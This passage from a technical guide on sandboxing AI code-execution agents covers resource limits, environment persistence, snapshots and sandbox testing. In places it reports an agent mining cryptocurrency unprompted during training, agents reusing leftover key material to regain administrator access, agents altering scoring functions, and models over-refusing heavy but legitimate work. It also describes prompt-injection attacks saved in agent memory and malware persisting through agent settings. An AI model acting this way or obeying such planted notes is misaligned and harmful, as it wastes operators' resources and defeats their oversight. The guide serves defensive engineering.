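A session can exhaust several resources besides processor time and memory. The kernel supports a limited number of processes at once, so a program that keeps starting copies of itself can prevent any new process from starting on the host. A disk with free space can still run out of file entries, the records that hold each file's details, because even empty files need one. All sessions on a host share the speed of its disk and network connection. Every command's output also takes up room in the model's input, and the operator pays for those tokens.

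Linux limits most of these resources with control groups, or cgroups. A cgroup is a set of processes whose combined resource use the kernel measures and limits, including any processes they start later. Cgroups can contain other cgroups, and according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Control Group v2*, an inner cgroup cannot override the limits on the one that contains it. The limits are off by default, so the operator has to set each one.

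**Processor time.** `cpu.max` holds two numbers, an allowance and a period, both in microseconds. A setting of `100000 100000` gives the group 100 milliseconds of processor time in every 100 milliseconds, which is one full core, and `200000 100000` gives it two. Once the group has used its allowance, the kernel pauses its processes until the next period, so the program takes longer but gets no error.

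**Memory.** The kernel can pause a program, but it can't easily take back memory the program is using, so memory has a soft limit and a hard one. Above the soft limit, `memory.high`, the kernel slows the group down and tries to reclaim memory, for example by dropping cached file contents. It never kills a process for crossing this limit, and in extreme conditions the group may go well over it. If the group reaches the hard limit, `memory.max`, and the kernel can't free enough memory, it kills a process in the group. This may leave the others half working, unless the operator sets `memory.oom.group`, which makes the kernel kill them all together.

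If the operator keeps a workspace in memory, its files count towards these limits too. The operator should also limit swap, the disk space where the kernel moves data when memory runs short. The Linux kernel documentation describes memory tracking as "not completely water-tight", so the host needs some memory in reserve.

`pids.max` limits the number of processes and threads. At the limit, starting another fails with an error, but those already running continue.

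**Disk speed.** `io.max` limits the group's reads and writes on each disk, in both bytes and operations per second. The kernel delays requests above the limit. `io.max` does not limit how much data the group stores. None of these settings limits network speed, which the operator has to limit at the sandbox's network connection.

With gVisor, the host cgroup contains the Sentry as well as the user's code, so its limits need to leave room for the Sentry's memory and threads. A microVM has a fixed amount of memory, and its guest kernel kills a process when the memory runs out. The operator still needs a cgroup around the virtual machine monitor to limit its use of the host's processor and disk.

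The table gives possible starting values for the chart service, including three limits that come from outside cgroups. The operator should replace these starting values with measured ones.

| Limit | Starting value | What happens to the code | What the model sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| `cpu.max` | 1 core | It pauses until the next period | A slow result |
| `memory.high` | 1.5 GiB | It slows down | A slow result |
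| `memory.max` | 2 GiB | The kernel kills it | An abrupt end, usually without a Python error |
| `pids.max` | 128 | It can't start another process or thread | An error message |
| `io.max` | 50 MB per second | Its reads and writes wait | A slow result |
| Disk quota | 1 GiB and 10,000 files | It can't save more data or create more files | An error message |
| Timeout | 60 seconds per program | The server stops it | Whatever the server reports |
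| Output cap | 20,000 characters | The server discards the excess or stops it | Shortened text |

### Disk quotas, timeouts and output caps

A disk quota should limit both bytes and file entries. In a microVM, a fixed-size virtual disk does this automatically. If the operator allocates more disk space to the sandboxes in total than the host has, the host's disk can still fill up while every session stays within its quota.

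A limit on processor time doesn't stop a program that waits forever for a reply, because waiting uses almost no processor time. The program still keeps its memory, so the server needs a wall-clock timeout, which limits the time since the program started. The clock has to run outside the sandbox, where the code can't change it.

When a command times out, the server has to stop every process that the command started. A Python program may have started a shell, which started a compiler. If the server kills only the Python program, the compiler can keep running after the server reports the timeout. If the model then reruns the command, two compilers compete for the same memory. Killing the processes one at a time is unreliable because new ones can start in the meantime. Writing `1` to the `cgroup.kill` file of the command's cgroup kills every process in the group, including any that start during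 the operation.

The server can put each shell command in its own cgroup inside the session's cgroup, then kill the command without ending the session. It can't do the same for code running in the interpreter process, because killing that process destroys the `sales` table. The server should first send an interrupt, which Python normally turns into an ordinary error, and kill the process only if the code is still running a few seconds later. Long calculations in C code may not respond to the interrupt, just as they did not stop at the time limit in pysandbox. If the server has to kill the interpreter, it should tell the model that the variables are gone, so that the model reloads the spreadsheet.

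Output also needs a limit at the point where the server records it, because shortening the text just before it reaches the model does not stop it from filling storage. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang et al., 2026) describes the sandbox platform on which DeepSeek trains its agents. The platform saved all output so that users could retrieve it later. One agent ran a command that prints the same text endlessly, and its output filled tens of gigabytes of storage.

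A clear message can help the model recover when a command is killed. The prototype in *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tells the agent how much memory the killed command had used and suggests a smaller task. The model could then, for example, load only two columns of a spreadsheet instead of all forty. Without the message, it might run the same program again. Zheng and colleagues tested the prototype only by replaying recorded memory use, so they have not yet shown how well live agents respond to its messages.

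Resource limits don't prevent every crash. At DeepSeek, an agent ran an ordinary search of the whole file system, including special files that expose the kernel's state. Reading one of them triggered a bug that crashed the kernel.

### Why the model can't enforce the limits

*Running in CIRCLE?* (Chua, 2025) tests whether models refuse to run programs that use a lot of processor time, memory or disk space. Its CIRCLE benchmark, published in July 2025, has 1,260 requests. Sixty ask directly for such a program to be run, and the other 1,200 pair each of 60 different requests with each of 20 cover stories, such as calibrating a company's test servers. Chua gave the requests to seven OpenAI and Google models with working code interpreters and recorded what happened when the code ran.

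The models refused between 0.5% (GPT-4.1) and 7.1% (o4-mini) of the requests, and o4-mini also completed the largest share, 70.2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro timed out on 65.1% of requests, which Chua links to Google's 30-second limit on each run.

The models rarely refused heavy work, but these figures don't show that the work harmed any host. Chua kept the requests within the normal limits of such interpreters, such as 1–2 GB of memory. One request was to create a million small pandas objects and report how much memory they used. An honest developer might ask for the same thing, so refusing such requests would often be a mistake. The outcome labels are also uncertain, because a single model, GPT-4.1, assigned them. Young and Moody found that none of the thirteen collections they reviewed, including CIRCLE, reported a standard measure of agreement between judges.

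Chua concludes that cover stories weaken the models' defences, but o4-mini refused more often when there was a cover story. It refused 7.4% of those requests and at most one of the 60 direct ones. All seven models are now old, but the practical problem remains, because a model often can't tell from a program's text how much memory it will need.

An agent may also use resources for something nobody requested. *Let It Flow* (2025), the report on training Alibaba's agent model ROME, describes a case in which Alibaba Cloud's firewall raised alerts about traffic from the training servers, including signs of cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside attacker. It then matched the alert times to its training records and found that the agent had started the activity itself, through its tools, although no task called for it. The agent had diverted graphics processors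 to mining, which raised the company's costs.

The episode happened during training, so it doesn't show how often a finished product would do the same. On a public service, a malicious user is a more likely source of mining. `cpu.max` doesn't distinguish mining from a long legitimate calculation, but it limits how much computing either can use. Blocking the network removes most of the incentive, because a miner has to send its results somewhere to earn money. The operator should still look for sessions that run at full processor speed for hours.

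### What agents actually use

Zheng and colleagues recorded memory and processor use every second during 144 software tasks. Claude Code performed the tasks in containers with no resource limits, using Claude Haiku 4.5 in 33 runs and GLM-4.7-Flash in 111.

Memory ran out long before processor time. The agent program itself used about 185 MB. Tests and installations pushed memory use to between 500 MB and 2 GB for a second or two. Peak use ranged from 197 MB to 4 GB, depending on the task. If each container reserved 2–4 GB for its peak, a machine with 128 GB could hold 32 to 64 of them. Processor use averaged 13.2% of one core with Haiku and 7.6% with GLM.

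In the most extreme task, memory peaked at 4,060 MB, 15.4 times its average of 264 MB. A hard limit at the peak would leave more than 90% of the memory idle most of the time, while a limit near the average would kill the session during its first burst. Memory use also grew when agents repeated commands. With each model, at least 85% of tasks included three or more runs of the same test command in a row. In the worst case these repetitions left 502 MB in use, so a limit high enough for the first run could be too low for a later one.

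These figures come from one agent program and one set of coding tasks. In the chart service, the agent program runs on the operator's server, so the sandbox doesn't need the 185 MB for it. The sandbox does need memory for pandas and the user's table, which can be much larger in memory than on disk.

In a much larger sample from DeepSeek's platform, about 90% of containers and microVMs used, on average, no more than 5% of the processor capacity they had requested. Half the containers lasted longer than 17.4 minutes and 1% longer than three hours, so memory stayed occupied long after the processor had gone idle.

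An operator can find suitable limits by first running typical tasks with far more memory than they should need. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, with six resource settings and found that tighter limits led to more infrastructure errors (*Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, 2026). These errors ended 5.8% of runs when each container was killed as soon as it exceeded its guaranteed allocation, 2.1% when the kill limit was three times as high, and 0.5% when there was no limit.

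Raising the limits to as much as three times the allocation hardly changed the agent's scores, because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. Without limits, the agent scored 6 percentage points higher than with the strictest setting, because it could use methods that need more resources. In one task, some models began by installing pandas and other data-science packages, and with tight limits they ran out of memory before writing any of the solution. This is another reason to install the chart service's packages in advance.

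Anthropic recommends setting the resources a session is guaranteed separately from the limit at which it is killed. Terminal-Bench used this approach to choose the time, processor and memory limits for version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0. The operator of the chart service could run a few hundred typical spreadsheets, set the kill limit above the peak usage of nearly all of them, and reject files that would need more.

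### How many sessions fit on one host

Suppose a host has 128 GiB of memory and the operator reserves 8 GiB for the host's own programs, leaving 120 GiB for sessions. If the operator sets aside the full 2 GiB for every session, 60 sessions fit, and the host has enough memory even if they all use their full share at once.

If sessions use only 0.4 GiB on average, 300 of them would just fit in the host's memory at average use. Their limits would add up to 600 GiB, five times the memory available. Setting limits that total more than the host's memory is called overcommitting. Cgroups allow it, but 300 sessions would leave no memory free for when their combined use rises above average.

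A simple model shows how the risk grows. Suppose a session uses 0.2 GiB while idle and 2 GiB during a burst. To average 0.4 GiB, it must burst one-ninth of the time, because 0.2 + 1.8 × 1/9 = 0.4. If *n* sessions burst independently, the number bursting at once follows a binomial distribution with a probability of 1/9. The host runs out of memory when 0.2*n* plus 1.8 times that number exceeds 120 GiB.

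| Sessions | Average demand | Chance of running out at a given moment | Time over capacity per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 24 GiB | None | None |
| 200 | 80 GiB | About 3 in a million | Less than a second |
| 250 | 100 GiB | About 2% | About half an hour |
| 300 | 120 GiB | About 48% | More than 11 hours |

On these assumptions, 200 sessions would be fairly safe and 250 would not. But sessions aren't fully independent, because many shops may want charts on the first day of the month and an attacker can start bursts on purpose. With 200 sessions, an attacker who holds 25 of them at 2 GiB each raises average demand to the full 120 GiB without any of those 25 exceeding its own limit.

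When a host runs out of memory, its kernel may kill an honest user's session, so the operator needs a way to reduce demand before then. DeepSeek's hosts check their free capacity before accepting a new sandbox and reject it if they are too full. DeepSeek's platform also pauses a training job's sandboxes when the job stops temporarily. It moves a container's memory to disk, or saves a snapshot of a microVM and shuts it down, then restores the sandbox when the next request arrives.

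Zheng and colleagues instead slow down less important sessions. They replayed recorded memory use from three agents that together needed about 1,233 MB but had only 1,100 MB. Without their controller, the kernel killed one of the agents' processes. With it, all three finished, and the high-priority one took 2.8% longer. The prototype needed changes to the Linux kernel that were still under review, so most operators can't use it yet.

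They also doubt that an operator can predict memory use from past runs, since three runs of one task produced three different solutions and took between 222 and 402 seconds. *TenonAgent* (2026) nevertheless predicts memory use from the meaning and scope of the work as well as from past use. A public service should keep its hard limits even if such predictions become accurate, because a hostile user can behave normally and then suddenly change.

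MicroVMs are harder to overcommit because a guest kernel doesn't return freed memory to the host unless the operator turns on reporting. Huang and colleagues turned it on and made guests clear out cached files they no longer used, which reduced memory use over time by 21.2%. Sharing one copy of the image files among microVMs reduced peak use by 40.2%. All of these sandboxes served one company's training, but a public service may have to stop sharing copies because of the timing leaks between tenants.

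Overcommitting the processor is less dangerous, because the kernel can take processor time back at any moment. A busy host slows sessions down but doesn't need to kill them. However, *TideSand* (2026) reports that competition between sandboxes changed how long tools took and affected benchmark results. In the chart service, a program that takes 40 seconds on a quiet host could exceed its 60-second timeout on a busy one. To protect urgent tasks, the operator can lower the priority of background work. DeepSeek did this and also kept background work from sharing a physical core with urgent tasks. Together, these measures cut the urgent tasks' slowdown from 45.2% to 17.3%.

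### Limits without cgroups

A program without administrator rights can't always create cgroups, so some lightweight sandboxes track resource use themselves. Sandlock's supervisor adds up the memory that a process requests through system calls and ends the process if the total exceeds the limit. It also counts new processes, and it limits processor use by repeatedly pausing and resuming the program.

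This is weaker, partly because the supervisor counts the address space a program requests, which can be far larger than the memory it uses, so a low limit may kill harmless programs. It also misses memory growth that doesn't pass through the calls it watches, and its process count leaves out threads. Wang and Zheng consider these limits sufficient for buggy code that the user trusts, but say cgroups are stronger against code that deliberately tries to exhaust the kernel's memory.

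The older Linux command `ulimit` limits memory for each process separately, so ten processes with a limit of 2 GiB each can request 20 GiB in total. The chart service should use cgroups and could add `ulimit` as a second check.

### Budgets for users and accounts

Because one person could open a hundred sessions, the operator also needs to limit how many sessions a user can run at once and how much the user can consume in a day. With the limits above, a user who ran two sessions at full speed would use 48 core-hours a day. A daily budget of 10 core-minutes would cut that by a factor of 288 and still leave enough for hundreds of charts that take a second or two each.

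Idle sessions cost money too. Suppose a host costs $6 an hour. With 60 sessions on it, each costs 10 cents an hour, and with 200, each costs 3 cents. If a user works for 5 minutes and the operator keeps the session for another 20, 80% of the session's cost is for idle time. Stopping the session after 5 idle minutes would cut its total cost by 60%, but the user might return to find the `sales` table gone unless the operator saves a snapshot. Operators who rent an interpreter may pay per session instead. Chua put OpenAI's price at about $0.03 per session in 2025, so a script that opened 10,000 sessions would have cost the operator about $300 before any charge for the model.

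Running the model can cost more than running the sandbox. A command's output usually stays in the model's input for the rest of the task, so the operator may pay for it again at every step. An output of 20,000 tokens followed by 30 more model calls adds 600,000 input tokens. If the server cuts the output to 1,000 tokens, the total falls to 30,000. Some providers charge less for repeated input, but the cost still grows with every call.

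Tests newer than CIRCLE measure attacks that raise this part of the bill. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) describes an attack that leads agents into long chains of tool calls. It raised energy use by a factor of about 100 to 560 and filled 35–74% of the graphics-processor memory available for the models' working context, where normal requests typically used less than 1%. The server could then handle fewer requests at once. The agent can still finish its task correctly, so the user may not notice the attack.

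*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping the budget outside the agent. Before each model call, a trusted server calculates the most tokens the call could use, then either reserves that many from the budget or refuses the call if too few remain. After the call, it returns any unused tokens to the budget. Retrying or replanning doesn't renew the budget. Interrupted work can continue only from a small shared reserve, which the agent can't refill. The server also limits the number of calls, the time for each one and the size of each result.

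Chen and colleagues' full design needs a fixed plan of subtasks and a way to confirm that each is done, for example by checking an order in a database. This suits routine company processes better than open-ended questions about a spreadsheet. The chart service can still use the reservation method with one token budget per request. Without that budget, a planted instruction that keeps the agent busy could use up an honest user's allowance for the whole day.

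Companies with many users also need a limit on the whole account. DeepSeek's platform does this with nested projects. A project can pass part of its quota to a subproject, but the subproject cannot exceed its parent's limits. Agents can create subprojects under the same rule, so an agent that starts ten helpers has to divide its quota among them.

If accounts are free, an attacker can open many and get a new budget with each. The operator can give new accounts small allowances, require a payment method for larger allowances, and set a daily spending cap for all free accounts combined. The cap should stop new free sessions automatically, since an email alert sent overnight may go unread for hours. Paying customers need separate capacity so that an attacker who exhausts the free budget can't shut them out as well.

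## What changes when the environment outlives a single task?

When a user stops working, the operator can delete the environment or keep it for the next request. Keeping it saves the user from uploading files and installing packages again. But it also preserves any changes that earlier programs made, so a later request can go wrong even if the user, the file and the new program are not at fault.

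### Monday's file and Tuesday's total

On Monday a user uploads twelve monthly spreadsheets to the chart service. Each ends with a row that adds up the orders above it, so a program that sums the revenue column counts everything twice. The model notices this and decides to drop the last row. With twelve files to read, it makes the change once, by replacing the pandas function that reads Excel files:

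```python
read_original = pd.read_excel
pd.read_excel = lambda file: read_original(file).iloc[:-1]
```

Monday's charts are correct. On Tuesday the user starts a new conversation in the same environment and uploads a file that lists three orders ($1,200, $800 and $500) and has no total row. The model writes an ordinary program to add them up and gets $2,000 instead of $2,500.

Python reports no error, and anyone who reviews Tuesday's program will find it correct. The pandas files on disk haven't changed, so their hashes still match. Importing pandas again doesn't help, because Python keeps each loaded module in memory and gives the same copy to every later program in that process. The server has to restart the interpreter process to restore the original function.

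This error happened without an attacker, but an attacker could plant an instruction that causes a similar change. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) describes deliberate tampering in arms control. The researchers altered radiation measurements by replacing two functions in numpy, the numerical library that pandas is built on, while the measurement program ran. The program's own code did not change, so checking its hash would not have revealed the tampering.

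*I-PTC* (Mao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) argues that hidden changes trouble agents less than human programmers, because an agent's input contains all its earlier code in order. This may hold within one conversation, but a model that starts a new conversation in the same environment has no record of the changes made in earlier ones.

A server can check whether an agent's code has altered its functions. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) describes a benchmark that ran agents' code in the same process that scored it. One fix saved copies of the scoring functions at start-up, compared the functions with those copies after each run, and reversed any changes. But such a check covers only the functions on its list, and the paper concludes that closing the gap requires stronger separation, such as running the agents' code in a separate process.

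### What else survives

| What survives | How Monday's work can affect Tuesday's | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Variables and altered functions | `read_excel` drops the last order | Restarting the interpreter process |
| Installed packages | The program imports a hostile or outdated version | Restoring a clean disk |
| Start-up and shell files | Planted code runs before the user's program | Restoring a clean disk |
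| Background processes and scheduled jobs | A leftover process copies or alters the new file | Stopping all processes and deleting the schedule |
| Caches | A program finds Monday's converted copy of `sales.xlsx` and uses it for Tuesday's file of the same name | Deleting the cache |
| Notes that the model rereads | A false note about the currency changes the figures | Correcting or deleting the note |
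| Credentials and open connections | Code reads a shop that only Monday's task needed | Revoking the token and closing the connection |

Restarting the interpreter restores the original functions, but a start-up file can replace them again moments later. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the npm malware that hit the AntV charting packages in May 2026 persisted by adding a command to the project's Claude Code settings and a task to its code editor settings. Clearing the conversation would not have removed either one. When somebody next opened the project, the command and task searched for credentials again and looked for other projects to infect.

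*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out that a malicious skill can write to the agent's instruction and configuration files, and that these changes remain after the user deletes the skill. The operator also has to restore those files from a copy made before the skill changed them.

A scheduled job can do harm without another request. The tests in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) include jobs that keep copying the workspace to an outside address after the user has left. Blocking network access stops the copying, but the job could still alter files.

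### Notes that the model rereads

Many agents save notes about the user or project and read them in later sessions. The model may trust a note more than it trusts a spreadsheet cell, even though the note is only text. The study of claw-like agents examined agents that kept their memory in plain files and didn't check who had changed them. When something else added a section to the file, the agent treated it as its own writing.

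In *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this leads to harm. They gave an agent a hostile request, which it could save in its memory, a file or a tool's stored data. They ended the session, discarded the conversation but kept the sandbox's state, and sent a harmless request in a new session. Across 486 cases and five models, the attack succeeded 41.9% of the time on average.

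The agent always received notes from files it loaded at the start of every session, but it received notes it had to search for only about half the time. False facts succeeded in 73.6% of cases, attempts to redirect the agent's actions in 35.5%, and attempts to change its preferences in 6.8%. A saved note with the wrong currency for a shop's revenue may therefore be more dangerous than one with an instruction to send the figures elsewhere.

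Four filters for hostile text caught at most 14.8% of the attacks when they first arrived and at most 36.2% when the agents later read them back from their notes. The five models tested did not include the strongest ones from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so the attack success rates may not apply to those. But *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that outside content could also plant false memories in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) found that agents that resisted direct attacks could still be vulnerable when they later reused stored information. An operator can't assume that a model that usually resists ordinary injections will also resist attacks saved in its notes.

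Anthropic expects this problem to grow as agents keep more material between sessions, and calls for classifiers that inspect it at start-up. The operator can also keep notes on its own server, record where each one came from, and ask the user to confirm any that the agent wrote after reading a stranger's file. The chart service can work without saved notes because the user's request and spreadsheet contain what it needs.

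### When customers share an environment

If an environment serves only one user, leftovers mostly harm that user's own work. But suppose the operator saves start-up time by deleting one shop's uploads and giving its environment to the next customer. The shop's `sales` table may still be in memory, with a converted copy in a temporary folder, and the new customer can ask the model to list them without escaping the sandbox. An attacker can also use the environment first and leave an altered function for the next customer.

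*Stateful Agent Backdoors* (2026) warns that shared memory and files can connect otherwise separate conversations, so the sandbox must restrict every channel that outlives a conversation.

Package installers cache downloads so that they don't have to fetch them again. If several customers' sandboxes can write to the same cache, a malicious customer can replace a package that another customer will install. A shared cache should therefore be read-only for sandboxes, like the package mirror.

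The writable package mirror that OpenAI's agents used as a message board also preserved secrets between runs. On 19 July, agents using a different internal model found material for an administrator's signing key, which agents from an earlier run had left in a part of the cache that required no login. OpenAI reports that the new agents used it to regain administrator access, which did not require any process from the earlier run to still be running.

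Cleaning an environment so that another customer can use it requires finding all such leftovers. Deleting it and starting a new one is more reliable, provided the new one doesn't connect to the old one's writable storage.

### A clean start from a snapshot

Snapshots make it practical to start from a clean environment often. The operator boots a microVM, loads Python and pandas, and saves the memory and disk before adding any customer data. Each new session starts from that snapshot instead of repeating the setup.

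*Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021), a paper from AWS, reports that Firecracker could restore a snapshot in as little as 4 milliseconds. By comparison, loading and initialising a customer's function on AWS Lambda could take up to 60 seconds. Firecracker saves time by reading memory from the snapshot only when the microVM needs it. Several microVMs can share the unchanged parts, and each stores its changes in its own memory.

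A snapshot copies any unwanted changes in the environment it was taken from. AWS's *Working with snapshots* lists background processes, scheduled jobs, installed packages and open connections among what a snapshot captures. If the operator saves the user's session on Monday night, Tuesday's copy will contain the altered `read_excel`. The operator should therefore build the shared snapshot from trusted software and never from a used session.

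Secrets in memory also end up in the saved files. Firecracker's snapshot documentation tells operators to encrypt these files and verify that nobody has changed them, because Firecracker's built-in check covers only one of the files and detects only accidental damage.

### Why two copies repeat random numbers

Computers often produce random-looking numbers with a fixed calculation that starts from an internal state, so two copies with the same state produce the same sequence. For example, Python sets the starting state of its `random` module when a program first imports it. If the operator takes the snapshot after that, every restored copy will give the same first number.

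If the chart service uses such a number to name each picture, two customers could get the same name, and one picture could overwrite the other. The same happens with any identifier that a program created before the snapshot. AWS's paper gives a less obvious example. Many services use a random token to recognise repeated requests. If two different requests have the same token, the service may treat them as one and carry out only the first.

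Repeated keys are worse, because a customer who can read the key in one copy also knows the key in another. Encryption can fail even if the key is secret. AES-GCM, a common encryption method, needs a different number, called a nonce, for each message under the same key. If two copies use the same key and nonce for different messages, the encryption is no longer secure.

The fix begins with a way for the microVM to detect that it is a copy. UAPI Group's *UAPI.14 VMGenID* defines a random 128-bit identifier that changes whenever somebody clones a virtual machine or restores it to an earlier state. According to Firecracker's *Entropy for Clones*, Linux has responded to this change since version 5.18 by adding fresh randomness to the kernel's generator. There is still a short gap between resuming the microVM and refreshing the generator. Since version 6.8, Linux has also sent a signal after the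 refresh, so the server can wait for it before running the user's code. On older kernels, the operator has to add fresh randomness explicitly before the user's code resumes.

This doesn't refresh generators that programs keep in their own memory, and Firecracker knows of no general solution for those. The operator has to deal with each one:

| What the copies share | What the operator should do |
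|---|---|
| State of Python's and numpy's generators | Reseed them after restoring and before running user code |
| State of OpenSSL, a common encryption library | Use a version that handles snapshots, such as the one AWS supplies |
| Keys, tokens and identifiers | Create them after restoring |
| Random seed file on disk | Delete it before taking the snapshot |
| Clock, which resumes from the time of the snapshot | Set it to the current time |
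| Network settings and open connections | Assign new settings and reconnect |

AWS's paper also proposed marking sensitive memory so that the kernel erases it when the microVM pauses. This would keep secrets out of the snapshot and make a random number generator reseed afterwards. But no such mechanism helps if a program creates an identifier, the operator takes the snapshot, and each copy then uses that identifier. The operator should take the snapshot while the program is idle and hold back new requests until everything has a fresh state.

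Saving one user's session overnight doesn't create this problem if the original stops and only one copy resumes. Firecracker's documentation describes that as secure. But if the operator restores the same snapshot again after a crash, the second copy can repeat random numbers the first already used.

### The case for keeping the environment

If a clean start takes milliseconds, the operator could give every program a new environment. The main drawback is that the agent loses its work. In *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026), a data-analysis agent made 1,213 errors over 150 rounds when each piece of code ran in a fresh interpreter, and 91 with a persistent interpreter. Most of the errors came from variables that no longer existed or from conflicting definitions.

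Mao and colleagues tested persistence on tasks such as scheduling and shopping. In eight comparisons that changed only whether variables survived, persistence raised the success rate by 0.6 to 5.7 percentage points, though several gains were within the normal variation between runs. Their full system, which also looked up tool descriptions as needed, cut tool calls for a follow-up question from about 27–30 to 4–8. When they reran GPT-5.4's pieces of code in an empty environment, 61% failed because they depended on earlier work.

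The loss can be much larger for an agent that has learned to rely on persistence. In *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts*, May, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to inspect items one by one and choose the most valuable set under a weight limit. The model achieved 77% of the best possible value when its variables persisted between steps. When the server erased them after each step, it achieved 61% and used 4.4 times as many tokens. With a limit of 25 tool calls per step instead of 80, it achieved 66% with persistent variables and only 7% without them, because each reset erased a partial list and the model used up its next calls rebuilding it.

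That result comes from 25 test tasks and an 8-billion-parameter model, so a stronger model might recover better. The result still gives operators a reason to test an agent under the reset policy they plan to use, and to tell the model which variables and files will survive.

Long projects benefit from a persistent environment in ways these tests don't cover. A coding agent may need an hour to install dependencies and compile a large program, then several days to work on it. Claude.ai's temporary file system limits damage, but Anthropic acknowledges that the lack of a persistent workspace also limits what Claude can do. A long-lived environment can be a reasonable choice for one user with one project, especially if it holds no credentials or unrelated files. The tests also provide little evidence about its risks, since Mao and colleagues' longest tasks had two requests, too few for outdated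 variables to build up as they might over days of work.

### Choosing when to reset

| New environment for each | What it stops | What can still cause trouble | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call | Anything left in memory, on disk or running | Files and notes the server copies back | Slower follow-up questions and more errors |
| Task | Changes that carry over to unrelated work | Errors within the task | Reloading at each new task |
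| Conversation | Monday's changes reaching Tuesday's conversation | Changes within a long conversation about several files | Uploading or reloading files in each new conversation |
| Scheduled rebuild | Changes made since the last rebuild, once the next one runs | Everything until then, and anything the rebuild copies back | Little from day to day; interrupted work at each rebuild |

Starting a new Python process for each call resets less than starting a new environment. It clears variables and altered functions but leaves installed packages, start-up files and background processes in place.

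To reset the sandbox after each task, the server has to know where a task ends. It shouldn't leave that decision to the model, because a planted instruction could tell the model to continue the old task. In the chart service, a new upload clearly marks a new task, so the server can start a fresh sandbox for each conversation and each later upload, and copy in the original files the user still needs. Follow-up questions about the same file stay fast because they reuse the sandbox. If the user uploads Monday's files together, they count as one task.

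A scheduled rebuild limits how long a hidden change can last. If such changes arrive at random times, a nightly rebuild removes them after 12 hours on average and a weekly one after three and a half days. A hostile package can steal a file much faster, so scheduled rebuilds can't replace limits on the network and credentials.

### Carrying over data but not code

To provide a fresh environment without losing the user's data, the server can save the data, discard everything else and load the data into a clean sandbox. Python's pickle format can save almost any object, including the `sales` table, but loading a hostile pickle can run code. CSV, a plain-text table format, avoids this problem but doesn't record column types, so pandas may turn the order number 00123 into 123. Parquet, another table format, keeps the types.

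Saving to files takes extra work. According to *CaveAgent* (2026), keeping data in live variables, as its system does, avoids converting objects and reading them from disk. The paper also says that files are better for data too large for memory and for work that must survive a restart. After a restart, the model will have to recreate its helper functions, which it can usually do from the conversation.

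A new sandbox with clean code can still load bad data. If the altered `read_excel` dropped an order and the server saved the resulting table, the order would be missing in the new sandbox too. The server should keep the original upload and repeat the calculation from that. A delivery note with planted instructions will also reach the new sandbox, because it is part of the data.

The operator should save a list of the installed packages instead of copying their files. The package mirror can record the name, version and hash of each package it serves to a session. When rebuilding the sandbox, the operator reinstalls those packages after checking whether the registry has withdrawn any or researchers have reported any as malicious. The list has to come from the mirror because hostile code in the old sandbox could alter a list made there.

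A coding agent also needs its project folder, which can contain the start-up settings that the AntV malware changed. The server can restore the project's source files from version control and take editor settings, hooks and agent instructions from a copy that the agent can't change. The user should review any changes the agent has proposed to those files before the new environment loads them.

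## How can an operator find out whether the sandbox holds?

The chart service now depends on dozens of settings, including a closed network, access to only a few files, memory limits and a fresh sandbox for each upload. An operator can get any of them wrong, and an update can change one without anybody noticing. The most direct way to find such mistakes is to run a test program in the model's sandbox that tries to do what the settings forbid.

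### Tests from inside the sandbox

The operator should start the test sandbox exactly as the service starts real ones, with the same image, account and firewall rules. Otherwise the test set-up may be correct while the live one is wrong. These checks would make a reasonable minimum for the chart service:

| What the test program tries | Result that passes | What the operator checks outside |
|---|---|---|
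| Look up a name under a domain the operator owns | No answer | The domain's name server received no query |
| Connect to a public test server, the metadata address and a neighbouring sandbox | Every attempt fails | The test server and the neighbour recorded no connection |
| Read fake secrets planted on the host and in another session | It can't find or open them | No fake secret appears in the program's output |
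| Exceed the limits on memory, processes, disk, time and output | Each limit takes effect at its set value | The host and other sessions keep working normally |
| Leave a file and a background process behind | Neither exists in the next task's sandbox | The host has no leftover process |

The outside checks are necessary because a program can't always detect whether its data got out. In the AgentCore case, data left through name lookups while the environment reported that it had no network access.

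A check can also pass for the wrong reason. If the test program lacks a library it needs, its connection fails and appears blocked. The operator should therefore run the same program in a deliberately open sandbox, where every check must report a problem. In the closed sandbox, the program must still be able to read `sales.xlsx` and save a chart.

An operator should run the checks at every release, including any change to the kernel, image or firewall rules. A few network checks should also run daily, because a provider can change its service without the operator releasing anything. AWS deployed a fix for the AgentCore leak and later withdrew it, so a customer who tested only while the fix was in place would have wrongly believed that the leak was still fixed.

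### What SandboxEval found

*SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) provides 51 such tests, written by hand in Python. It tests only the environment, whereas CIRCLE measures whether a model refuses a request. Nineteen tests look for information about the system, its folders and its files. Seventeen concern changing files or permissions, eight try to communicate with the outside, and seven cover dangerous operations such as filling the disk or shutting down the machine.

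The researchers ran the tests on Dyff, an open-source platform for assessing AI systems. Dyff runs untrusted code in gVisor without root privileges, limits its resources, gives it read-only copies of data and blocks nearly all network traffic. In the tests, it blocked every attempt to communicate with the outside or perform a dangerous operation. On a research laptop without a sandbox, all the communication attempts succeeded, and so did the attempts to restart or shut down the machine.

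The Dyff team also learned unexpectedly from the tests that code could read the container's environment variables (named values that a program receives when it starts), some of which held keys and IP addresses. The team then reviewed whether the container needed them. gVisor can't prevent this kind of leak, because the platform puts the values inside the sandbox.

Someone who knows the system has to interpret the results, because a raw count can make the risk look greater than it is. The tests counted 5,901 writable files, but the code could write only in the folder for temporary files and the one where Linux presents information about running processes.

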